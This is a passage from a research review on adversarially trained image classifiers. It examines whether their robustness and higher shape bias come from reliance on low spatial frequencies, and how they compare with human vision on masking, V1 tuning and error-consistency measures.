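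The experiment with wrong labels largely withstands these objections. Standard networks can learn from patterns that an attacker can change with a small perturbation, and adversarial training penalises relying on them. The experiment doesn't show that these patterns are high-frequency. Yin and colleagues thought they were probably related to the nearly invisible patterns in high-pass filtered photographs, but didn't test the connection directly.

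### The frequencies depend on the dataset

If adversarial training penalises fragile patterns, its effect on which frequencies a model uses should depend on the frequencies at which a dataset's fragile patterns occur. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) calculated how strongly changes at each frequency affected the output of standard and robust ResNet-18s under attack, and found large differences between datasets. On CIFAR-10, the standard network was most sensitive to high frequencies, and adversarial training moved the sensitivity towards low ones. On Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, the standard networks were already most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training only concentrated their sensitivity further in that range.

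The researchers then restricted the attacker to one frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks were more effective against the standard network and low-frequency attacks against the robust one. On the other two datasets, networks tended to be most vulnerable to the same frequencies before and after adversarial training, which improved resistance across the spectrum. The difference between datasets also appeared in another architecture, VGG-16, and in networks trained on shrunken ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet images, so image size alone doesn't explain it.

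The datasets also differ in how much useful information they contain at each frequency. Maiya and colleagues trained standard networks on images after randomly removing 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Removing most of the highest quarter had little or no effect on accuracy on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet.

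In another experiment, Maiya and colleagues varied how much of the attack used in training was at low frequencies. On ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet, a larger low-frequency share lowered ordinary accuracy and, up to a point, raised robustness. This conflicts with the simplest version of the frequency account, in which robust models lose accuracy mainly because they give up fine detail. If that were right, training against high-frequency attacks should have reduced ordinary accuracy the most. Many of the fragile patterns that standard ImageNet models use are therefore probably at low and middle frequencies.

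Maiya and colleagues conclude that it is not entirely true that adversarial training shifts a model from high to low frequencies. Their results are compatible with the filter tests, in which robust ImageNet models needed less fine detail than standard ones, because a model that already favours low frequencies can come to favour them more. But the results also mean that CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to the size and cause of the shift on larger photographs.

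### From low frequencies to shape

Gavrikov and colleagues use frequency to explain the rise in shape bias. They argue that texture is local and mostly at middle and high frequencies, so small changes at those frequencies can mislead a standard network that relies on texture. A robust network becomes less sensitive to these frequencies and relies more on low ones, which carry an object's overall layout. This makes it more likely to follow the shape on cue-conflict images.

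In a comparison of 17 sets of altered images, the cue-conflict images had a power spectrum fairly similar to that of ordinary photographs, whereas filtered images, noisy images and some others differed considerably. A cue-conflict image therefore gives a robust model roughly the usual mix of frequencies, so the model's use of shape probably isn't a side effect of missing detail.

The explanation is plausible but only suggestive, because low frequencies correspond only loosely to shape. The ResNet-50 trained on stylized images acquired a strong shape bias without relying more on low frequencies. Gavrikov and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain everything. For example, adversarial training made convolutional networks more accurate on stylized images but made the one transformer they could compare less accurate.

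The linear argument also suggests an explanation based on contrast. An object's outline often separates areas of very different brightness, while the variation within fur or fabric can be slight. An attacker with a small budget can overwrite slight variation more easily than an outline, so adversarial training might favour outlines even if outlines and textures had the same frequencies. This would fit Zhang and Zhu's saturation test, in which robust networks did much better than standard ones on images that had lost their fine shading but kept most of their contours.

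Contrast can't be the whole explanation either. The shape images in REFINED-BIAS are white lines on black, the highest possible contrast, yet most robust models were slightly worse at recognising them than the standard model. Robust models did better than standard ones on silhouettes, which have equally high contrast but large solid areas. This difference would be expected if coarse structure also matters, though line drawings and silhouettes differ in other ways too.

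### What changes inside the network

The linear argument predicts smaller weights for fine detail. These are easiest to look for in the first layer of a convolutional network, where the filters act directly on the pixels. Chen and colleagues compared standard and robust versions of three networks, and in all three the robust version's first-layer filters looked smoother and less varied. Edge-detecting filters often contained several colours in the standard networks but were often black and white in the robust ones.

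To measure roughness, they used total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights in a filter. Averaged over the convolutional layers, the results were:

| Network | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 110.20 | 63.59 |
| GoogLeNet | 36.53 | 22.79 |
| ResNet-50 | 18.35 | 19.96 |

Chen and colleagues write that robust filters are much smoother on average, but this holds for only two of the three networks. In ResNet-50, average roughness, measured by total variation, rose slightly, and only the early filters became smoother. ResNet-50 also had the largest increase in shape bias, so smoother filters throughout the network can't be necessary for that shift. Total variation is also an imperfect measure of roughness, because doubling every weight in a filter doubles its score without changing the pattern it detects.

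Smoother first-layer filters seem to block fine noise. Chen and colleagues added random noise to photographs and measured how much rougher the responses of AlexNet's layers became. The first layer's responses became rougher in the standard version but stayed almost as smooth in the robust version. This is direct evidence that the robust network discards some fine detail in its first layer, at least in AlexNet.

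The later layers are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues used Network Dissection, which compares the area of an image where a unit responds strongly with areas that people have labelled. A unit here is one channel, the output of one filter across the whole image. The labels cover about 1,400 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, textures and colours. Each unit gets the label whose area best overlaps its own, measured as their shared area divided by the total area they cover.

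Robust networks had more units for colours and textures and fewer for objects. In GoogLeNet, colour units increased by 102% and texture units by 34%, while object units fell by 20% and object-part units by 26%. In AlexNet, colour units increased by 117%, texture units by only 7%, and object units fell by 28%. The remaining object units also tended to detect simpler things. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer units for dogs and 13 fewer for cats, but 40 more for sky and 12 more for ceilings.

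A network can have both a stronger preference for shape and more texture units partly because Network Dissection labels units by what they respond to, which may differ from what the network uses them for. Its texture labels include "striped", "banded" and "spiralled", and a unit that detects stripes may also detect the straight edge of a knife. Some units labelled as texture could therefore help a network recognise contours.

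Chen and colleagues tested this by setting the output of one unit at a time to zero and rerunning the cue-conflict images. A unit's shape score is the number of images that the network classified by shape before this change but classified differently afterwards. Its texture score is the same count for images first classified by texture. One "spiralled" unit in the standard AlexNet, which responded to round things such as car wheels and clocks, had a shape score of 18 and a texture score of 22. A "banded" unit in the robust AlexNet, which helped the network recognise both the shapes and textures of knives and bottles, scored 17 and 19. By contrast, a "cobwebbed" unit in the standard network, which responded to fur, scored 3 and 17.

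On average, texture units in the standard AlexNet had texture scores almost twice as high as their shape scores, while in the robust AlexNet the two scores were about equal. Chen and colleagues conclude that most of the robust network's units detect simple features useful for both cues. But the scores are raw counts of the answers that change when a unit is removed, and the two networks start with different numbers of shape and texture answers. The standard AlexNet gives almost three times as many texture answers as shape answers, so removing a texture unit changes a larger share of the network's shape answers than of its texture answers. In the robust AlexNet, which gives nearly twice as many shape answers as texture answers, equal counts mean that a larger share of the texture answers change. The test shows that "texture" units contribute to shape answers, but it doesn't show that adversarial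 training made them less specialised in texture.

Similar changes occur without adversarial training. The ResNet-50 trained only on stylized images also had more colour and texture units and fewer units for objects and their parts. After further training on ordinary ImageNet photographs, it preferred texture again and gained object and part units. A higher shape bias therefore doesn't require more units that detect whole objects. This fits the visual anagram results, in which shape bias rose without a matching improvement in configural shape scores.

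## Is low-frequency reliance what makes a model robust?

Relying on low frequencies is not enough to make a model robust. Some ways of pushing a network towards coarse structure make it harder to attack, but the gains are usually far smaller than those from adversarial training, and sometimes there are none. Adversarially trained models can also become slightly more robust while regaining some use of fine detail. Their preference for low frequencies therefore seems to be partly a side effect of adversarial training, and it can't explain most of their resistance to attacks.

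### Blurring the input

The hybrid images and attack spectra that Li and colleagues analysed revealed only a correlation between robustness and low-frequency reliance. To test for a causal link, they put a fixed blur in front of a ResNet-18 and trained the network behind it on CIFAR-10. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. A pixel at horizontal distance Δx and vertical distance Δy gets the weight

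$$w(\Delta x,\Delta y)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(-\frac{\Delta x^2+\Delta y^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where Z makes the weights add up to 1 and σ sets the width of the blur. They chose a σ of 1.5 pixels, which kept ordinary accuracy at around 90%. On an image 32 pixels wide, this blur halves the strength of a wave with four cycles and reduces one with eight cycles to about 6%.

A second network had a filter based on principal components, the patterns of pixel values that account for most of the variation among the training images. The filter kept the first 512 patterns and discarded the rest. The first patterns are mostly low-frequency in natural images, so this filter also removed fine detail.

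Li and colleagues report that blurring made networks more robust to both attacks and common corruptions. They tried values of σ from 1 to 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and found that both too little and too much blur lowered accuracy on corrupted images. The same happened on ImageNet, where other robust models also fitted the pattern of the blurred networks less closely. They suggest that some robust features of larger images may not be low-frequency.

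Their networks trained with brain recordings also give mixed support. For the network trained with mouse data, the smallest change that caused a chosen error averaged 3.09/255 per pixel value, compared with 1.34/255 for the ordinary network. A network trained with monkey data improved from 1.93/255 to 2.64/255, but its half-power frequency fell only from 0.316 to 0.306. Hybrid images showed a clearer shift toward low frequencies in the monkey-trained network, but it was smaller than the shift in the mouse-trained network. Li and colleagues suspect that the monkey recordings also taught the network robust features that aren't low-frequency.

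Networks can become more robust and rely more on low frequencies without being trained on brain data. Both effects also appeared in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024), where networks were trained to reflect pixel similarities between images.

### Training on low-pass images

Huang and colleagues got a very different result with the networks they trained only on low-pass images. These networks classified ordinary images well, but they misclassified almost every image under a 20-step attack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The table shows accuracy under that attack.

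| Dataset | Standard | Low-pass images | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 0.05% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.3% |

On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, attacks on the low-pass networks were mostly confined to the frequencies present in the training images, so a filter that removed all other frequencies would have left much of the attack in place.

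This result is compatible with the benefit of blurring because the two studies measured robustness differently. Li and colleagues measured the smallest change that fooled the network, whereas Huang and colleagues set a fixed limit of 8/255 on the change. Even for the mouse-trained network, that limit is about three standard deviations above the average change an attacker needed. Attacks at that limit would succeed on nearly every image, so the network would score close to zero even though it had become more than twice as hard to fool. The fixed-limit test can't rule out a small benefit from low-frequency reliance, but it shows that any such benefit is far smaller than that of adversarial training.

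Shao and colleagues point out that the blur layer also alters the gradients an attacker follows, so some of its apparent benefit could come from less effective attacks. Li and colleagues reduced this risk by running several attacks on each image and keeping the smallest successful change.

Training on low frequencies can fail because, as in the linear case, faint patterns are fragile at any frequency. Ordinary training on low-pass images doesn't stop a network from giving large weights to faint patterns, so the network may learn fragile low-frequency patterns. A fixed blur has a similar weakness. It reduces the fine detail in the image and in the attack by the same factor, so the network that follows it can partly undo the protection by learning larger weights.

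Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, changed a network's sensitivity directly. During training, they applied the Fourier transform to the loss gradient and rewarded the network when low frequencies dominated the result. For a single row of frequencies with magnitudes $M_1$ to $M_l$, from lowest to highest, the score is

$$B_{\text{low}}=\prod_{i=1}^{l} M_i^{\alpha_i}$$

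where the exponents fall in equal steps from 1 to −1. With three frequencies they are 1, 0 and −1, so the score is the lowest frequency's magnitude divided by the highest's. Making the whole gradient smaller leaves the score unchanged, so the reward targets the network's balance of frequencies and not its overall sensitivity.

Networks trained this way resisted attacks better in some settings, while training that rewarded reliance on high frequencies made them more vulnerable. Chan and colleagues' results are among the best evidence that frequency reliance has some causal effect on robustness. But the method can also indirectly change a network's overall sensitivity, which could explain part of the gain.

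A preference for low frequencies can also make a network more fragile. In *Frequency Regularization* (2025), a penalty on large weights made a network rely more on low frequencies. The penalised network was more robust to reduced resolution than the unpenalised one, but it lost accuracy faster when random noise affected all frequencies.

Training on blurred images likewise has narrow benefits. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, trained AlexNet on 16 everyday classes. A network trained only on blurred images did well only near the level of blur used in training. One trained on an equal mix of blurred and sharp images recognised objects across a wide range of blur, but it improved little on images that contained only high frequencies and did no better than a standard network when grey squares covered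 parts of the object. The study did not test adversarial attacks, but its results suggest that learning to use coarse structure mainly helps when fine detail is missing.

### Constraints on low and high frequencies

The effect of low-frequency reliance also depends on the dataset. In *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021) trained networks to give similar outputs for an image and for filtered copies of it. Their loss was

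$$L = L_E + \lambda_1\lVert f(x)-f(x_{\text{low}})\rVert_2^2+\lambda_2\lVert f(x)-f(x_{\text{high}})\rVert_2^2$$

where $L_E$ is the ordinary classification loss, f(x) is the network's output before conversion to probabilities, and $x_{\text{low}}$ and $x_{\text{high}}$ are the low-pass and high-pass copies. Setting λ₂ to zero constrains only how the network handles low frequencies. With both terms, the network must give similar outputs for either copy.

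They used CIFAR-10, SVHN (small photographs of house-number digits) and Small ImageNet, a set of 224-pixel images that they grouped into ten broad classes. The attack had an L-infinity limit of 0.03, or about 7.7/255, close to Huang and colleagues' limit. The table gives the highest accuracy under attack that any filter setting produced without adversarial training.

| Dataset | One constraint, low or high | Both constraints |
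|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 41% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 12% |
| Small ImageNet | 0% | 36% |

The 41% on SVHN came from a low-frequency constraint. Most of the information that identifies digits is at low frequencies, and even the standard SVHN network was insensitive to high-frequency noise. On CIFAR-10 and Small ImageNet, where useful information covers more of the spectrum, no single constraint gave any protection. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10.

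The Small ImageNet result is the more serious challenge to the low-frequency explanation, because the network became more robust when it had to use high frequencies as well as low ones. In the best setting, the low-pass copy kept frequencies up to 40 cycles in each direction and the high-pass copy kept those above 20, so both contained the frequencies between 20 and 40, which may have contributed to the gain. Bernhard and colleagues conclude that a network doesn't have to be forced to rely on low frequencies to be robust.

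These figures are the best of several settings. A slightly different low-frequency filter gave 0% on SVHN, and some combinations of both constraints gave 0% on Small ImageNet. Bernhard and colleagues checked for misleading gradients, but they report results for only one kind of attack, and a stronger one might lower the scores.

On CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training gave 84% accuracy on unaltered images and 55% under attack. Adding a low-frequency constraint raised accuracy under attack to 60% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 79%. Adding a high-frequency constraint also raised accuracy under attack to 60%, but left accuracy on unaltered images at 84%. If low-frequency reliance were the main source of robustness, the high-frequency constraint should have made the model easier to attack.

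### Returning high frequencies to robust models

Two later methods shift the balance of frequencies inside an adversarially trained network in opposite directions. *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (Bu, Huang and Cui, 2023) splits the responses of some layers into low and high frequencies and gives the low ones more weight. The network learns the weights, but the low frequencies always count at least as much as the high ones. During training, the filter that separates them gradually narrows from half the frequency range to an eighth.

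Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, tried to restore high frequencies with a module placed after the first convolutional layer. The module uses a high-pass filter to estimate where that layer's responses contain fine detail. It then splits the responses into two parts, passes the high-frequency part through three extra convolutional layers, and adds the two parts back together. An added loss term discourages the network from giving too little attention to the high-frequency part.

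Both groups tested their networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, using L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255. Each cell shows accuracy before and after adding the module to ordinary adversarial training. WRN-34-10 is a wide ResNet with 34 layers, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Method | Network and dataset | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
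| More low frequencies (Bu) | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.1% → 82.9% | 47.4% → 49.3% |
| More low frequencies (Bu) | WRN-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 85.3% → 86.0% | 51.4% → 51.9% |
| More high frequencies (Zhang) | WRN-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 85.2% → 85.9% | 51.7% → 53.8% |
| More high frequencies (Zhang) | WRN-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 60.9% → 61.9% | 27.9% → 30.3% |
| More high frequencies (Zhang) | ResNet-18, Imagenette | 83.8% → 85.4% | 54.7% → 57.6% |

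Restoring high frequencies raised both kinds of accuracy in all three comparisons. The two-point gain under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 is much larger than the standard deviation across five training runs, which was 0.38 points. The modified networks were also 0.2 to 2.2 points more accurate on attacked images made with other networks. Misleading gradients in the modified networks can't explain that gain, because the attacks didn't use those gradients.

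The benefit for ordinary accuracy is less reliable. When Zhang and colleagues added the module to two other versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 0.7 and 2.8 points, but ordinary accuracy fell by 0.4 and 0.7 points.

They also trained networks that used only one part of the divided responses. The network with the high-frequency part scored 46.3% under AutoAttack and the one with the low-frequency part scored 46.1%, compared with 47.1% for the undivided network. The similar scores may not mean that fine detail can be as robust as coarse structure, because the "high-frequency" network could still have used coarse structure. The module divides the responses by multiplying them by an attention map, which emphasises places with fine detail without removing the low frequencies there.

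It is also unclear how much the two methods oppose each other. Bu and colleagues placed their modules near the ends of the network's stages, where each response covers a larger area of the image, so a high frequency among those responses can correspond to fairly coarse structure in the image. Both methods also add adjustable components, which might help regardless of how the methods change frequencies, although Zhang and colleagues' module enlarged WRN-34-10 by only about 0.1%.

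These results show at least that adversarial training doesn't find the best balance of frequencies by itself, and that moving a model further towards low frequencies isn't the only way to make it more robust. They leave open whether a model could use fine detail as freely as a standard one and remain robust, because every network in the table was adversarially trained.

### Networks aligned with the human visual cortex

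Shao and colleagues tested whether a frequency preference is enough to make a network robust without adversarial training. Among their networks trained to imitate the human visual cortex, those guided by later areas were more robust. Across the networks, robustness had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the share of attack power below 3.5 cycles per image, and 0.98 with the share between 28 and 56 cycles, a middle band that people depend on to recognise objects.

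The researchers then trained new ResNet-18s on 50 ImageNet classes, each to rely mainly on one frequency band. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they randomised the phases of the waves outside that band. This kept the strength of every wave but destroyed the structure in the other bands, making them less useful for classification. They left the test images intact before attacking them with L-infinity perturbation limits from 1/255 to 7/255.

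A preference for the middle band made networks less robust despite its correlation of 0.98, and a stronger preference reduced robustness further. Low-frequency preferences produced robustness similar to or slightly better than that from standard training. Encouraging both bands together most closely reproduced the frequency profile of the brain-guided networks, but it also reduced robustness.

For a fair comparison, Shao and colleagues also trained two low-frequency networks with nearly the same recipe as the brain-guided ones. One shifted towards low frequencies about twice as much as the brain-guided networks, and the other about four times as much. The first was no more robust than any of the seven brain-guided networks. The second was only as robust as a brain-guided network that had hardly shifted.

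Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) put the result more strongly in *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge*, an abstract for the May meeting of the Vision Sciences Society. They report that the imposed preferences "fail to improve adversarial robustness" in every condition. The discrepancy may be due to different methods, since the abstract describes filtering and added noise, while the main experiments in the full paper randomised phases. Networks trained on filtered images in the full paper also showed no gain.

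Low frequencies still seem to contribute to robustness. Networks became less robust when the researchers randomised the low frequencies in their training images, more so than when they randomised the middle band. The experiments also cover only one architecture and one way of imposing a frequency preference, so building frequency preferences into individual units might work better.

Shao and colleagues suggest that a network's robustness depends more on how it arranges its internal responses than on its reliance on low frequencies. Earlier work found that brain-guided networks group images of the same category more tightly and separate the categories more cleanly. Features that stay stable when an object's appearance changes help with this, and many of them are low-frequency. Learning stable features could therefore lead a network to prefer low frequencies, but a network that learned only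 this preference could still rely on unstable features.

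## How close does this bring models to human cue use?

Adversarial training brings models closer to people on some measures of cue use but further from them on another. Robust models classify images by shape more often than standard models do, and their errors overlap somewhat more with people's errors. The preferred spatial frequencies of units in their early layers are also closer to those of neurons in the monkey visual cortex. But noise disrupts robust models over a much wider range of frequencies than it disrupts people, and adversarial training seems to widen that range.

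### Critical-band masking

Critical-band masking finds the spatial frequencies people need to recognise an object, using the fact that they can still recognise it when noise is added at other frequencies. Harvey Fletcher developed the method to study hearing, and Solomon and Pelli later used it to show that people recognise letters through a narrow band of spatial frequencies. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, applied it to photographs of objects and tested 14 people and 76 networks on the same images.

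1. Turn an ImageNet photograph grey and reduce its contrast to 20% of the original, so that strong noise doesn't push pixels past black or white.
2. Add random noise confined to a band one octave wide. There are seven bands, centred on frequencies from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image, and four strengths of noise.
3. Have the observer assign the picture to one of 16 everyday classes.
4. For each band, find the strength of noise that lowers accuracy to 50%.
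5. Convert these thresholds to sensitivities and fit a bell curve to them.

The curve is

$$s(x)=A\exp\left(-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where x is a band's position in octaves above the lowest band. The sensitivity s is 0 if accuracy stays above 50% under the strongest noise and 4 if the weakest noise brings it down to 50%. The observer's bandwidth is the width of the curve at half its height, which is about 2.35σ octaves.

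People had a bandwidth of 1.00 octave, with a peak at roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image. This surprised the researchers, because objects vary much more in size and detail than letters do. The networks' bandwidths ranged from 2.30 octaves for a standard vision transformer to 5.98 for a ResNet-50 trained at L2 epsilon 1. An octave is a doubling of frequency, so 5.98 octaves span a factor of about 63, nearly the whole range tested.

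The study included the ResNet-50s that Salman and colleagues released, with L2 perturbation budgets from 0 to 5. Bandwidth generally grew with the budget, moving further from the human value, but the network with the widest band had a budget of 1, not 3 or 5. The thresholds are rough because each combination of band and strength had only 30 to 40 images, which gives an accuracy near 50% a standard error of 8 or 9 percentage points.

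Bandwidth doesn't explain why adversarial training raises shape bias. Across all 76 networks, those with narrower bands tended to have a higher shape bias, and bandwidth alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias. Adversarial training goes against this trend because it increases both bandwidth and shape bias. The more robust adversarially trained networks also had wider bands, although Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing a network's band might make it more robust.

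### Why masking and filtering disagree

A wide band can be consistent with the filter tests, in which robust models needed less fine detail than standard ones, because filtering measures which information a model uses, while masking measures how much noise harms it. The two methods also give different results in people. Subramanian and colleagues consider their findings broadly compatible with a preference for low frequencies, because the networks' bands were centred there, but they say the two approaches still need a quantitative comparison.

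This distinction can't resolve every disagreement. Yin and colleagues also added noise, and their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was far more robust to high-frequency noise than the standard one. The band could have widened mainly at its low-frequency end, where the adversarially trained network did slightly worse. The studies also used different datasets, and only the masking study reduced the contrast of its images.

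The low contrast may have distorted the masking result. Gavrikov and colleagues found that a standard ResNet-50 averaged 84% accuracy on reduced-contrast images, while the version trained at L2 epsilon 3 averaged 32%. If low contrast alone brings a robust model close to 50% accuracy, a little noise in any frequency band will take it below the threshold, so the model will seem sensitive to noise in every band and the fitted curve will be wide.

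Suppose a network scores 90% on the low-contrast images without noise, and the weakest noise lowers its accuracy by 30 points in one band and 5 points in each of the others. Somewhat stronger noise takes accuracy below 50% only in the first band, so the curve is narrow. If the network starts at 54% and loses the same number of points, the weakest noise takes accuracy below 50% in every band. The curve is then flat, even though the network is still most sensitive to noise in the first band.

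This explanation is an inference that the masking study doesn't test. It fits the study's finding that more robust networks also had a higher peak sensitivity to noise. It would be weaker if the researchers' image normalisation restored some of the lost contrast before the images reached the networks. Repeating the test at several contrasts, and reporting each network's accuracy without noise, would show how much of the widening is real.

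### Preferred frequencies in the visual cortex

Neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process visual input, respond most strongly to patterns of particular spatial frequencies. In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) compared these preferences with those of units in standard and robust networks. They showed each network small striped patches in ten orientations, ten spatial frequencies and ten phases. A unit's preferred frequency was the one that produced its strongest response.

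They did this in the layer whose responses best predicted those of macaque V1 neurons, then compared the distribution of preferences with published measurements from macaques. Their similarity score is based on the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and a higher score means a closer match.

| Network | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, robust version at L2 epsilon 3 | 0.763 | 0.817 |
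| ResNet-18, robust version at L-infinity 0.5/255 | 0.771 | 0.790 |

The improvements are modest. The scores had standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.04 across 1,000 simulated experiments, so the ResNet-18 difference is about half a standard deviation. The ResNet-18 was also trained with an eighth of the usual L-infinity perturbation budget, which may be why the change was so small. Both robust networks still had many units that preferred the highest frequency tested, whereas few macaque neurons do.

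The comparison also depends on an assumed scale. Researchers measure a neuron's preferred spatial frequency in cycles per degree of the visual field, but a network receives only pixels. Kong and colleagues treated each image as 6.4 degrees wide, so 56 cycles per image became 8.75 cycles per degree. Assuming a wider image would lower every unit's preferred frequency and could change how well the network matches the neurons.

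A second comparison doesn't require that conversion. The researchers used principal components to divide a layer's responses to natural images into independent patterns of variation, ordered from largest to smallest. In V1, the variance of the nth pattern falls roughly as

$$\lambda_n\propto n^{-\alpha}$$

with α close to 1. A smaller α means that the later patterns, which mostly reflect fine details of the image, account for more of the variation. According to a theory by Stringer and colleagues, a system with α below 1 can respond very differently to two almost identical images. The robust networks had higher values of α than the standard ones across their layers, but these were still far below 1. The robust networks also predicted the responses of individual V1 neurons better.

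These results support a shift towards the early visual system without contradicting the masking result. V1 contains neurons with many preferred frequencies, yet people recognise objects through a band one octave wide. A network could have a realistic mix of preferred frequencies in an early layer but combine them differently from people in the layers that determine its answer.

### Do robust models make the same errors as people?

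Two observers with the same accuracy can succeed and fail on completely different images. Error consistency measures whether they tend to be right and wrong on the same ones. As Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, write it,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Suppose a person gets 70% of images right and a model gets 60% right. By chance, both would be right on 42% and both wrong on 12%, so $p_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.54. If they actually coincide on 66% of the images, κ is 0.12 / 0.46, or 0.26.

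A κ of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means the observers are right and wrong on exactly the same images. When two observers are equally accurate, κ equals the share of images on which one would have to copy the other's success or failure, while responding independently on the rest, to produce the same overlap.

Gavrikov and colleagues calculated error consistency between models and people on the 17 sets of altered images from Geirhos and colleagues. Geirhos and colleagues had shown each image to several people for a fifth of a second. The robust networks in this comparison were trained at an L2 epsilon of 3 or an L-infinity epsilon of 4/255.

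| Model | Standard | Robust, L2 | Robust, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.186 | 0.228 | 0.226 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.179 | 0.239 | 0.247 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 0.192 | 0.243 | 0.240 |
| XCiT-S12 | 0.195 | not tested | 0.241 |

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports that people averaged 0.43 with one another on this benchmark. Adversarial training therefore closes about a quarter of the gap between ResNet-50 and people, compared with about three fifths of the gap in shape bias on cue-conflict images.

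Error consistency (κ) depends partly on accuracy. A large difference in accuracy between two observers limits how high κ can go, and if one observer makes no errors, κ is 0 however the other performs. Klein and colleagues point out that people are usually closer in accuracy to one another than to models, which makes higher scores between people more likely. Closer accuracy doesn't obviously explain why ResNet-50's κ rose after adversarial training, though. Averaged over the 17 image sets, the difference between its accuracy and people's was about 19 points before the training and 17 afterwards.

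The scores are also noisy. When Klein and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the 52 models that Geirhos and colleagues had tested, every model's interval overlapped with that of its nearest neighbour in the ranking, although the gap between people and models remained clear. A rise of 0.06 in one network's error consistency would therefore be weak evidence, but error consistency rose under both norms in all four architectures that had a standard version for comparison. These results are not fully independent, because all the models were tested on the same images and compared with the same people.

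### Blurring a standard model's input

Standard models can also become more like people on these measures without further training. Wolff and colleagues blurred the test images given to a large CLIP model. A blur of 2.5 pixels raised its error consistency from 0.28 to 0.37 and its shape bias from 60% to 96%. A standard ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 80% with a blur of 3 pixels, compared with 72% for the highest-scoring robust ResNet-50 that Gavrikov and Keuper tested.

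A model can therefore make more human-like choices just because it receives less fine detail. Adversarial training might raise error consistency in the same way, by reducing the use of high frequencies, without making the model better at recognizing shape. Wolff and colleagues did not test this explanation on robust models. Their blurred CLIP model also lost six points of accuracy on the altered images, which brought it level with people at 72%. This loss could account for part of its gain in error consistency.

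The researchers attribute the benefit of blurring to the limits of human vision. The eye's optics and early visual processing weaken fine detail, especially when a picture appears only briefly. The blur that produced the highest error consistency was close to the one that best matched measured human contrast sensitivity at 200 milliseconds. When the researchers filtered the images with the human sensitivity curve, the model's error consistency was 0.365, about the same as with the best blur.

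This result is hard to reconcile with the masking study. On an image 224 pixels wide, a blur of 2.5 pixels halves the strength of waves with about 17 cycles across the image and removes about 85% at 28 cycles. It suppresses most of the band from 28 to 56 cycles, where noise disrupted people most. Viewing conditions may explain the discrepancy, since people in the masking study could look for as long as they liked. The frequencies that count as human-like may therefore depend on the task, so a model that relies on lower frequencies isn't necessarily closer to people in every setting.

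### Images on which robust models disagree

Similar scores on photographs and standard test images can hide disagreements elsewhere. Reznik and colleagues looked for such disagreements by generating images that two robust models confidently assigned to different classes. They used BigGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers and a choice of classes into a picture. An evolutionary search adjusted its input u to minimise

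$$L(u)=-\log f_1(A\mid x(u))-\log f_2(B\mid x(u))$$

where x(u) is the picture, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the probabilities that the two models assign to classes A and B. The loss is low only if the first model is confident that the picture shows, say, a lion while the second is equally confident that it shows a race car. Because the generator had learned from photographs, most of the pictures contained something that looked like an object.

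The study used 1,008 pictures, made with four robust models and eight classes. Ten of the sixty participants judged each picture by choosing between two classes. A person's choice matched the majority choice of the other nine about 86% of the time. Each model matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to make it disagree with another model. Agreement stayed near 50% even for pictures on which all ten people agreed.

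The design guarantees an average score of 50%, because the two models being compared always disagree and people have only two choices, so each choice matches exactly one model. The finding is that none of the four models did consistently better than the others. If one model's boundaries between classes had matched people's, it could have scored about 86%, while the others scored below 50%.

Reznik and colleagues got a better estimate of the overall gap by showing the same pictures to 17 other robust models that had not been used to make them. On average, these models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 did not agree with people significantly more often, but all had been selected for robustness at the same budget, L-infinity 4/255, which may have hidden a broader trend.

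The researchers tested no standard models, so their results show that robust models differ from people but not whether adversarial training reduces the difference. An earlier study by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte suggests that it can. They used networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 to generate images on which robust and standard models disagreed, and people's judgments tended to agree with the robust model's.

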